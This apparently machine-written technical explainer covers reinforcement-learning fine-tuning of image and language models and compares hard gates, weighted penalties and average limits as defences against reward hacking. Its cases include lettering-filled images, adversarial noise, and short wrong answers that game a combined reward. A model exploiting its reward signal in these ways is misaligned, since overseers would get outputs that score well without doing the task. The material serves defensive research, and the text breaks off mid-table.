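# Hard Safety and Artifact Gates in the Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Generative Models

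## How generators are fine-tuned on a judge's score, and how they exploit it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of many generative models, which produce images, text, video or speech. By then a model has learned from a large set of examples what plausible outputs look like, and fine-tuning changes which of them it tends to produce. The model generates some outputs, an automatic judge scores them, and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. The judge may be a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of images, such as the widely used PickScore, or a rule, such as a program that reads the lettering in an image and counts the wrong characters. Either kind only approximates what people want, and a model trained heavily on its scores often drifts towards outputs that it scores too highly, such as malformed hands, noise that resembles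 texture, or a street scene filled by one enormous sign.

A hard gate is one defence against generators exploiting the judge's score. A separate detector checks each output for a particular defect or for unsafe content, and an output that fails loses the credit it would have earned, however high its score. Gates are this strict because of how the training works and because milder defences don't fully prevent exploitation.

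### One training step

Much of the current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. Training changes the "policy", which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

In one step, the model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt and the judge scores each of them. The training program then computes a group-relative advantage for every output:

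$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of output $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes outputs that score above the group's mean, which have a positive advantage, more likely and those below it less likely. The size of the advantage determines the strength of each update.

Suppose four images of a red bicycle score 0.77, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.63. The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training pushes the model strongly towards the first image and away from the last, while the two in the middle have little effect.

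The advantages depend only on how the scores compare within the group. Scores of 0.707, 0.701, 0.699 and 0.693, with a tenth of the spread, would have given exactly the same advantages. A trivial quirk in the judge's scoring can therefore affect training as much as a serious difference in quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists this magnification of small differences among the reasons why image generators go wrong under such training.

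GRPO also uses clipping, which is meant to keep one lucky batch from changing the model too much. For each output, the program divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction that training is pushing it, the output stops contributing to the update.

### An image generator as a policy

A language model fits this scheme because it picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each pick has a probability. Diffusion and flow-matching models, which make most of today's generated images, instead turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. In a flow-matching model those steps are normally deterministic, so a given prompt and starting noise can produce only one image. Training then has little to explore and no convenient probability to raise or lower.

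*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gets around this by adding a little noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel so that the distribution of half-finished images at each step stays the same. Each step is then a random draw from a Gaussian distribution centred on the point the network predicts, and the program can compute the probability of any draw. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the policy is the probability of the action given the state. The judge scores only the finished image, so every step that led to it gets the same advantage.

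Generating whole groups of images takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues found that 10 steps per image were enough during training, compared with 40 in normal use, which made training more than four times faster. Their method raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. The model's accuracy at rendering requested text rose from 59% to 92%.

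### When the score rises and the images get worse

Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies it in images when the scores go up but people rate the pictures lower. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition, in which a judge is hackable relative to the starting model if some policy that maximises the judge's score does worse than the starting model on the true objective. A policy that improves on the starting model by less than hoped doesn't meet this definition.

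Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) document a clear case in *GRPO-Guard*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO to render text, and its text score rose from 0.58 to 0.94 in 480 training steps. They also computed a "gold score", the average of three other image judges not used in training, scaled so that the starting model scored 1.00. The gold score fell to 0.88. In samples from about the midpoint of training onwards, the lettering took up more and more of each image, until the model produced correct text and very little else. This did not lower the text score, which did not depend on there being a scene behind the letters. The model also got worse at counts, colours and positions, and its GenEval score, which measures these, fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

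Training on other judges caused different damage. Training on GenEval for 1,860 steps raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered the gold score to 0.84. Another generator, FLUX.1-dev, developed horizontal and vertical stripes in its images when trained with DanceGRPO, a related method. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found high-scoring artifacts of this kind with every type of judge it examined.

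Part of the fault in the GRPO-Guard experiments lay with clipping, which is meant to limit updates. The ratios of new to old probability were mostly below 1, so outputs with a positive advantage, the ones the judge overrates, never reached the upper limit and were never clipped. After Wang and colleagues rescaled the ratios and evened out update sizes across denoising steps, the text-rendering run ended with a gold score of 0.99 at nearly the same text score. Human evaluators, who compared 100 pairs of images on each of two tasks, also preferred the repaired version's image quality. On GenEval, though, the repair raised the gold score only from 0.84 to 0.89. Wang and colleagues concede that no repair of this kind can remove hacking that comes from the judge's own limitations.

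When PickScore was the target in that paper, the gold score rose to 1.16, but the faces came out nearly identical from one random seed to the next and the bodies were distorted. PickScore and the three gold judges all model general image preference, so it is not very surprising that they miss the same defects. Images with similar scores can also differ in quality. The method in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reached benchmark scores comparable to Flow-GRPO's, but its images won 70% of comparisons on image quality when PickScore was the target and 85.3% on aesthetics when the target was legible text. Adding more general-purpose judges may help, but it does not guarantee that any of them will penalise a distorted body.

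### Adversarial noise

Adversarial noise is harder to understand as a failure than an image full of lettering. It is a pattern that raises the judge's score by exploiting the network's internal sensitivities, without improving the picture.

The clearest description of how a judge's score gets exploited comes from work on search at generation time, where the model's weights stay fixed and a program looks for starting noise that leads to a high-scoring image. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) observes that search methods that follow the judge's gradient, the direction in which its score climbs fastest, often exploit high-frequency patterns that are at first too faint to notice. The score rises, and then visible artifacts and collapsed textures appear. The paper's own method freezes the fine detail of the starting noise and searches only its coarse structure, which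 by default is 1 dimension in 256. This loses little because changes to the fine detail hardly alter the image's content.

This evidence applies only indirectly to reinforcement learning, because GRPO uses the judge's scores and never its gradients, which gives it a less direct route to such patterns. It still seems to reach them, since He et al. name extreme saturation and visual noise as typical "adversarial solutions" of fine-tuned generators. The sampling procedure may also contribute. The noise that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add at each step can remain in the finished training images, as the later Flow-CPS work found, and this makes the judge's scores for those images less accurate.

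### The KL penalty and its limits

The standard precaution against all this is a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's distribution away from that of the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[R(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of $\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the starting model rarely made. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Language-model training commonly uses the same objective. In Flow-GRPO the charge at each step works out as the squared distance between the two networks' predicted directions, multiplied by a factor that depends on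 the noise level.

Liu and colleagues trained models with and without the penalty. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval, but DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. In the text-rendering runs, accuracy was 0.93 without the penalty and 0.92 with it, while the DeQA score was 3.66 without it and 4.06 with it. When PickScore was the judge, the quality measures held up even without the penalty, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the overlap between PickScore and those measures. However, the model trained without the penalty settled on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly the same picture. The penalty prevented this loss of variety.

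So the KL penalty does a great deal of good, and any account of gates has to start from there. It also made training longer, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional hacking on certain prompts. The mathematics suggests why some hacking should survive. The policy that best satisfies the penalised objective has a known form, which He and colleagues use in their analysis:

$$p^*(x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

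The starting model might make two images equally often, one sound and one malformed, while the judge scores the malformed one 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained policy then makes the malformed image $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the sound one. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 lowers the ratio to about 1.6. No value of $\beta$ makes the sound image more common, because the penalty measures distance from the starting model and does not measure defects.

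A stronger KL penalty also holds back good images. If the starting model is a hundred times less likely to make an excellent image than a mediocre one, the excellent image must score about $4.6\beta$ higher to become equally likely after fine-tuning. At $\beta = 0.4$ that is 1.8, more than the whole range of a judge that scores from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues respond by applying the KL penalty only to the roughly one-tenth of images whose score looks suspiciously high compared with the rankings of two other judges. They call this a gate, which can be confusing because it only controls where the penalty applies, and an image the judge has overrated still keeps its score.

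### What a gate changes

A gate here acts directly on the credit each output receives in training. Suppose a model produces two pictures of a pianist. The first has dramatic lighting and a hand with six fingers, and the judge scores it 0.9. The second is plainer, with sound hands, and scores 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first picture gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1. Without a gate, training then moves the model towards producing hands with six fingers.

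If we add a detector for malformed hands and set the reward to 0, the bottom of this judge's scale, when a picture fails, the rewards become 0 and 0.7 and the advantages become −1 and +1. Training now favors the second picture instead of the first. The same would happen if the first picture had scored 0.99, whereas a fixed deduction of 0.1 would have left that picture ahead. But if the detector misses the sixth finger, the picture keeps its full reward.

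Here, "critic" means the detector. The word has an older use in reinforcement learning, where the critic in an actor-critic algorithm is a network that estimates how much reward to expect. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) calls GRPO "critic-free" because it has no such network. A GRPO run can still use any number of detectors.

Gates are also used in language-model training, where they often check for correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model that increased its total reward through desirable behaviours while its answers got worse. In this one project, the problem stopped when those behaviours were rewarded only if the answer was correct. According to the account, a meaningful fraction of attempts must pass the gate, or the model will not learn the intended behaviours.

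Developers can put the same kind of check in other places, with different effects. A filter after deployment stops users from seeing a failed image, but the model still makes such images as often as before. Screening the training data keeps the model from imitating defective examples but doesn't discourage defects it already produces. A check in the training reward acts on the model's own fresh outputs and changes how likely they are to recur. It also exposes the critic to sustained optimisation, since an image with a defect the critic misses still receives full credit, and training will reinforce that defect. A deployment filter faces a weaker form of this pressure when a system generates many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one that passes. From here on, "gate" means the check in the training reward.

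## Choosing between a gate, a weighted penalty and an average limit

A critic's verdict doesn't by itself determine what training does with a defective output. The developer can subtract a fixed amount from the output's score, cancel the score altogether, or cap how often defects occur across many outputs. Let $s(x)$ be the judge's score for output $x$, and let $d(x)$ be 1 if the critic finds a defect and 0 if it finds none. A weighted penalty with weight $w$ gives the reward

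$$R(x) = s(x) - w\,d(x)$$

while a gate gives

$$R(x) = (1-d(x))\,s(x)$$

An average limit restricts the policy as a whole:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[s(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[d(x)] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of defective outputs the developer will tolerate. Training programs usually enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which works like the weight $w$ except that the program raises it while the share of defective outputs exceeds $\varepsilon$ and lowers it when the share falls below $\varepsilon$.

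Suppose a model can make two images for a prompt, a clean one that scores 6 and a defective one that scores 9. A penalty of 2 lowers the defective image's score to 7, so training still favours it. A gate lowers that score to 0, so training favours the clean image. With an average limit of 5%, the multiplier rises while more than 5% of images are defective, and once it passes 3, the clean image scores higher. But the highest-scoring policy within the limit still makes the defective image 5% of the time, for an average score of 6.15 instead of 6.

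### When a large penalty is as strict as a gate

The penalty in the example is weak only because 2 is a small number. If the judge's scores run from 0 to 10, any penalty above 10 ranks every defective image below every sound one, much as a gate does. So when the judge's range is known, strictness alone is no reason to prefer a gate.

Many judges give scores with no known range. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a judge to score the helpfulness of a language model's answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. The training assumes that the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well, so the scale has no natural zero, and it has no upper limit either. A penalty of 10 that is large enough at the start of training may be too small once the policy has found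 outputs that the judge overrates by 50.

A gate can also fail when the reward scale has no natural zero. If a dull but sound image scores −3 and the gate gives a defective one 0, the defective image gets the higher reward. Multiplying by zero is safe only when sound outputs never score below zero. Otherwise, the developer has to give defective outputs a score lower than any a sound output is likely to get.

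A very large penalty can leave GRPO with little signal for telling good images apart, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which one extreme value inflates. Suppose three defect-free images score 6, 7 and 8 and a defective one scores 9. A gate turns the 9 into 0, and the defect-free images get advantages of +0.24, +0.56 and +0.88. A penalty of 100 turns the 9 into −91, and the same three images get +0.55, +0.58 and +0.60. Training still moves away from the defective image, but the advantages of the best and worst defect-free images now differ by only 0.05, compared with 0.64 under the gate.

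A fixed penalty also preserves the ranking among defective outputs, because it subtracts the same amount from each. A defective image that scores 9 still ranks above one that scores 5. If every image in a group is defective, the penalty cancels out of the advantages, and training reinforces the highest-scoring defective image just as it would without a critic. A gate gives every defective image the same reward, so such a group has no effect on training.

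Ranking failures can be useful if the ranking reflects how bad the defects are. If the critic measures severity, the penalty can be larger for a missing arm than for a slightly bent finger. A penalty suits flaws such as mild blur, which people might accept in exchange for a better picture. A gate makes more sense for a defect that good lighting or composition can't make up for, provided the critic can detect it.

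### What a gate does to the feasible policies

An output is feasible if it passes every critic, and a policy is feasible if it produces only such outputs. A gate lowers the reward of infeasible policies but still allows the model to learn them. Without a KL penalty, perfect optimisation would produce a feasible policy as long as each prompt has at least one feasible output with a positive score. With the penalty, the best policy has the exponential form given earlier, so it can still produce infeasible outputs.

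The penalised objective can be written as a single sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[R(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

Dividing the weights $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$ by their total $Z$ turns them into probabilities:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $R(x)$ and putting the result back into the objective gives

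$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $p^*$.

A gated output has a reward of 0, and $e^0 = 1$. It therefore keeps the weight it had in the starting model, and its share shrinks only because the weights of rewarded outputs grow. If the starting model makes defective outputs 20% of the time, and every sound output earns a reward of 1, the defective share of the best policy is

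$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is 8.4%. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 0.001%. It never reaches zero for any positive $\beta$.

We can use the same formula to compare the rules on the two images from before. For the table, we assume the starting model makes the defective image 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$.

| Rule | Reward, clean | Reward, defective | Defective share of the best policy |
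|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 6 | 9 | 83% |
| Penalty of 2 | 6 | 7 | 40% |
| Average limit of 5% | 6 | 4.4 | 5% |
| Gate | 6 | 0 | 0.06% |
| Penalty of 10 | 6 | −1 | 0.02% |

With the average limit, the multiplier settles at about 4.6, just large enough to hold the defective share at 5%. The penalty of 10 leaves fewer defective images than the gate does because it makes their reward negative.

The result in each row depends on the gap between the two rewards, which under a gate equals the sound image's score. Gates therefore work least well on prompts that the model handles badly. On a prompt where the model's sound images score only 0.5, the same gate would cut the defective share from 20% to just 13%.

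Only an infinitely negative reward brings the share of defective outputs to zero, since $e^{-\infty} = 0$. GRPO can't use one, because a single infinite value leaves the group with no usable mean or standard deviation. Developers who need to eliminate defects, not just make them rare, therefore still need a filter on the finished system. That filter can remove only the defects its detector catches.

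### A comparison on language models

All of this describes ideal policies, which real training may never reach. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules fairly directly under GRPO by training language models on two yes-or-no rewards at once. The primary reward was for a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward was for something easier, such as a short answer. Training on the sum of the two often produced models that gave short, wrong answers. When asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4, while the model trained on the sum used 8 tokens and answered 1.

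Their alternative, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes the auxiliary reward conditional on the primary one, which they call the anchor. With $R_P$ for the primary reward, $R_A$ for the auxiliary reward and $\gamma$ for the size of the bonus, the training reward is

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \gamma R_A}{1 + \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the value in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 even if it is short, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short answer earns 1.

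Li and colleagues use a small mathematical model to explain why the sum collapses. A policy can respond to a prompt in three ways, one of which earns nothing. The easy response always earns the auxiliary reward and also earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The harder response earns both rewards with probability $\eta$, and otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$. Here $\eta$ measures how often the two goals coincide, and $\rho$ how reliably a real attempt at the task succeeds. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the easy response averages 1.1 under a plain sum and the harder one 1.01, because the easy response always earns at least one reward.

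Their first theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, gives some credit for either one alone, and never gives less credit for an extra success. If $\rho$ and $\eta$ are both below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the easy response to 1, whatever the starting policy. In one simulation, the harder response began at 45% and the easy one at 5%. The harder response became more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates the easy one had 99% of the probability.

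The second theorem concerns the gate, with the primary reward as the anchor. The same updates drive the probability of the *harder* response to 1 from any starting point, for any positive $\gamma$, as long as $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1. In the same simulation this took about 400 updates. Both theorems describe the long-run result for a single prompt, with random variation averaged out. They show the direction in which each rule moves the probability, but for some values of $\rho$ and $\eta$ it takes more than a million updates to reach the long-run result, and a real training run may stop well before then.

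The experiments used hard mathematics problems and two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. One setting gave an auxiliary reward for answers under 200 tokens, which can still be correct. The other gave it for a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives the share of 1,498 held-out problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

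| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
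| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The gate was the only combination that worked in all four columns. With the brevity reward, it scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower than training on correctness alone, and answers became 33% shorter on the smaller model and 44% shorter on the larger one. Under the equal sum, answers shrank to an average of 9 tokens. In the brevity runs, the larger model's collapsed versions still scored higher than the starting model, but that baseline is misleading because the starting model's answers averaged 497 tokens against a cap of 512, so many were probably cut off before reaching a result.

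Li and colleagues also adapted the approach of *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, which was built for image generators, to their two rewards. It did no better, scoring between 0.03 and 0.20 across the four columns. A KL penalty did not fix the equal sum either. At a strength of 0.01 the models still collapsed, and at a strength of 1 they barely improved on the starting model. On programming problems, with a reward for fast programs, the gate again matched correctness-only training, while the equal sum fell below the starting model.

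The results are less one-sided on Llama, a second model family. With the reward for negative answers, the gate was the only combination Li and colleagues tried that did not collapse. With the brevity reward, though, the Lagrangian version kept accuracy above 0.6 on both Llama models, close to the gate's 0.66 and 0.63. Every method that shortened answers on those models was less accurate than rewarding correctness alone, which gave 0.77.

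Even with the gate, 72% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were wrong after training with the brevity bonus, about the same as the 69% after correctness-only training. Although short, wrong answers received no reward, they made up 39% of its answers, compared with roughly 7% after correctness-only training. The model probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then did the same on those it couldn't. Withholding reward from a failure therefore doesn't prevent it from becoming more common as the model learns something else.

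### How a small weight loses its meaning

Three of the four runs collapsed even though correctness had a weight of 0.9 and the auxiliary reward only 0.1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation caused the collapses.

Suppose the model gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, two of them short, and the auxiliary reward for short answers has a weight of 0.1. The two short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so each short answer gets an advantage of +1.73. The advantage would be the same with a weight of 1 or 0.0001. When no answer in the group is correct, only the auxiliary reward varies, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight.

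The safe auxiliary weight therefore depends on how hard the prompts are. In a version of the model where no response can earn both rewards, Li and colleagues computed the largest auxiliary weight, relative to the primary one, at which a real attempt still wins over the easy response. If a real attempt succeeds 70% of the time, the limit is 0.88. At 50% it is 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the starting policy. At 20% even a relative weight of 0.001 lets the easy response take over. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that works for most of them can fail on the rest.

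The training runs fit this account. On the smaller Qwen model, auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 all ended with nearly 100% negative answers, and lowering the weight only delayed this collapse. The larger model, which solves more of the problems, did not collapse at a weight of 0.1 in that setting. Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. In the mathematical model, this makes the weight matter again, because the easy response then wins only if its relative weight exceeds $\rho$. However, Li and colleagues ran Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, and those runs also collapsed.

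The same arithmetic applies to an artifact penalty, so its effect on training varies from group to group even when its weight is fixed. If the judge gives every image in a group the same score, a penalty of 0.01 on the defective ones separates them from the rest at full strength. If the judge's scores differ by several points, the same penalty has almost no effect.

### Why another strict gate collapsed

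The minimum rule is also a strict gate. With two yes-or-no rewards, the minimum is 1 only if both are 1, so an answer that fails either test gets 0. The gate formula at the start of the section reduces to this rule when the judge's score is yes or no. Training with this rule still collapsed in three of the four columns and stalled at 0.387 in the fourth.

In the mathematical model, the easy response and the harder one each pass both tests with probability $\eta$. The minimum rule therefore gives them the same average reward and does not steer training toward the harder one. Whichever response is more common at the start tends to become more common.

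In the training runs with the brevity reward, a long correct solution earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, and nearly all of the starting models' correct solutions were long. A bare guess was short and occasionally right, so it occasionally earned a reward. With the reward for negative answers, a model could earn a reward only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution, so every update that came from a reward favoured negative answers. The larger model ended up giving a negative answer 76% of the time.

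Trust-Anchored Gating gives a correct but long answer half the reward. It therefore requires correctness but not brevity, whereas the minimum rule requires both. The exact size of the bonus seems to matter much less. When $\gamma$ was varied from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, the accuracy of its individual answers stayed between 0.25 and 0.28.

### When the check is the easy part

In these experiments the anchor was correctness, the harder of the two goals. A safety or artifact check may well be the easier one. An image model can avoid malformed hands by producing a plain grey rectangle, and a language model that refuses every request produces very little harmful text.

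The theorem for the gate doesn't cover that case, and training could go wrong even in the theorem's own model. If the easy reward is the anchor, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the easy response now averages 0.55, because it gets the full reward one time in ten and half of it the rest of the time just for passing the check. The harder response passes the check only one time in ten and averages 0.1, so training would favour the easy response, even when it does nothing but pass the check.

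The problem is the half reward for passing. A veto avoids it by cancelling an output's reward when the output fails and adding nothing when it passes. A grey rectangle that passes a veto gets only its judge's score, which should be low. If the judge's score is a yes or a no, the veto becomes the minimum rule again and has the weakness just described. A graded score gives the generator more to learn from, because better images earn more than poor ones among those that pass. It therefore seems sensible to use a safety or artifact gate only to cancel reward, and to let the judge's score set the reward for outputs that pass. The evidence from Trust-Anchored Gating supports cancelling reward, but it doesn't show that an artifact gate would work as well on an image generator.

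Li and colleagues also propose a way to choose the anchor automatically. They train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, on the theory that easily exploited rewards push a model towards strange behaviour. This method selected correctness in every setting. They acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what people want. The method could also pass over an artifact check if the quickest way to satisfy it is to produce a blank image. A developer might still want to gate on that check because the defect is unacceptable.

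### Limits on the average

An average limit suits developers who can accept a small failure rate and don't want to guess a weight. Dai and colleagues brought the idea to language-model safety in 2023. Besides the helpfulness judge, they trained a cost model whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They first wrote the safety requirement as a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit.

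Safe RLHF compared its adaptive penalty weight with seven fixed ones: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 and below sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adaptive weight when GPT-4 evaluated the answers. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, according to human labellers. That drop can't be attributed to the adaptive weight alone, because each round also brought new data and newly trained reward and cost models, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to provoke harm.

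At any given moment, an adaptive weight works like a fixed one, as the 4.6 in the earlier table shows. Its advantages are that the developer doesn't have to find the right value and that the value can change as the policy does.

The Lagrangian runs in the Qwen experiments are weak evidence against average limits on defects. Li and colleagues set the constraint so that at least half the answers had to show the auxiliary behaviour. In one setting, half of all answers had to be negative, although only about 5% of the correct ones are, so any policy that met the limit would get at least about 45% of the problems wrong. The runs do show that relaxing a weight doesn't necessarily undo what the policy learned under it. Once more than half the answers showed the behaviour, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the models had not recovered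 by the end of the run.

A more serious objection to average limits is that very safe outputs can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Suppose a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. In one of their tests, the starting model had an average cost below 0, but nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because it already met the limit.

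Counting defects instead of averaging a signed cost removes part of the problem, because an output can't have fewer than zero defects. But good results on some prompts can still offset bad results on others. A 5% limit, for example, allows a model to fail every time on one prompt in twenty if it never fails on the rest.

Peng and colleagues respond by replacing each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$. A very safe answer then counts as 0, and in their example the average becomes +2.5, which breaks the limit. The average of such costs can only be 0 if no answer is unsafe, so this amounts to the per-answer requirement that Dai and colleagues had given up. The weight on unsafe answers grows with every violation and never comes down. In each batch, safe answers are trained for helpfulness alone, and unsafe ones on the combination

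$$\frac{\text{helpfulness} - \lambda \cdot \text{cost}}{1 + \lambda}$$

Helpfulness carries half the weight when $\lambda = 1$ and a tenth when $\lambda = 9$. The method therefore behaves like a weighted penalty that approaches a gate as $\lambda$ grows. It never becomes a gate, because the program caps $\lambda$ to keep training manageable.

On the Alpaca-7B language model, the new method raised the share of safe answers from 44% to 96%, compared with 91% for the average limit of *Safe RLHF*. These percentages somewhat overstate safety because they come from a cost model that Peng and colleagues also used in training. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the figures were 72% for the new method and 51% for the average limit. The gap was similar on Llama3.2-3B, at 69% and 46%. In the *Safe RLHF* version of Alpaca, safe answers compensated for unsafe ones. Its average cost was −12.5, far inside the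 limit, but about 9% of its answers still had a cost above 0. The new method's rule targets every answer, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of them unsafe.

A model can break an average limit even when it appears to meet it, because the developer estimates the average cost from a sample of prompts and the true average may be higher. To address this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the limit during training to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, the sample average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They then test the finished model on held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns no model. Under standard statistical assumptions, the probability that it returns a model that breaks the limit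 is at most a value the developer chooses in advance.

With that figure set at 10%, thirty trials on a small model produced no failures. This is encouraging but not very precise, since a procedure that fails 5% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing all thirty. In a separate comparison, the older *Safe RLHF* method met only the three loosest of five limits, while the new method met all five. Chittepu and colleagues ran that comparison only once and don't claim that it is conclusive. The safer models were not noticeably less helpful. GPT-4 rated their answers more helpful than those of *Safe RLHF* in 55 of 100 cases and less helpful in 30.

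The guarantee covers only the average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts like those in the test. A model can therefore pass with a few very harmful answers among many harmless ones. The guarantee also stops applying if users start sending different kinds of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues mention people who reword a request to get around a safety check, which shifts the mix toward prompts the test didn't sample.

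## Finding the failures and building critics that detect them

Each of these rules needs a critic that can recognise the defect, so the developer must first find out which defects to look for. They are hard to predict because they depend on both the judge and the starting model. A practical way to find them is a pilot run without gates. The developer trains the model on the intended judge, generates images from the trained and starting models for the same few hundred prompts, and has people or an independent evaluation model choose the better image in each pair. The developer then studies the trained model's images that scored highly with the judge but lost the comparison, since further training would make such images more common. Defects that recur in these images are candidates for a gate.

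Comparing images from the starting and fine-tuned models tends to miss defects that the starting model already had. If both models draw malformed hands in a third of their images, the hands will seldom affect which image wins. So it also helps to look through some high-scoring images on their own.

### What pilot runs have found

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* is in effect a set of pilot runs. The researchers trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images token by token, with rewards from three different models. HPS is trained on people's preferences between images. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. ORM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt. Another run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

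The HPS run drifted towards vivid colours, dramatic lighting and busy backgrounds, until the images looked oversaturated and followed the prompt's layout less closely. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. With Grounding DINO or ORM, the model instead settled on plain, object-centred scenes that were flatter and less varied. The combined run made steadier, more moderate gains, but its images were still oversaturated.

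Broken objects appeared in every run. The models drew bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, and in one case merged a human body with a bear's head. To test whether existing judges could detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had labelled one as artifact-free and the other as containing artifacts. The table shows how often each judge scored the artifact-free image higher. ImageReward is another preference network, MANIQA is an automatic measure of image quality, and ArtifactReward is a critic that the researchers built themselves.

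| Judge or critic | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
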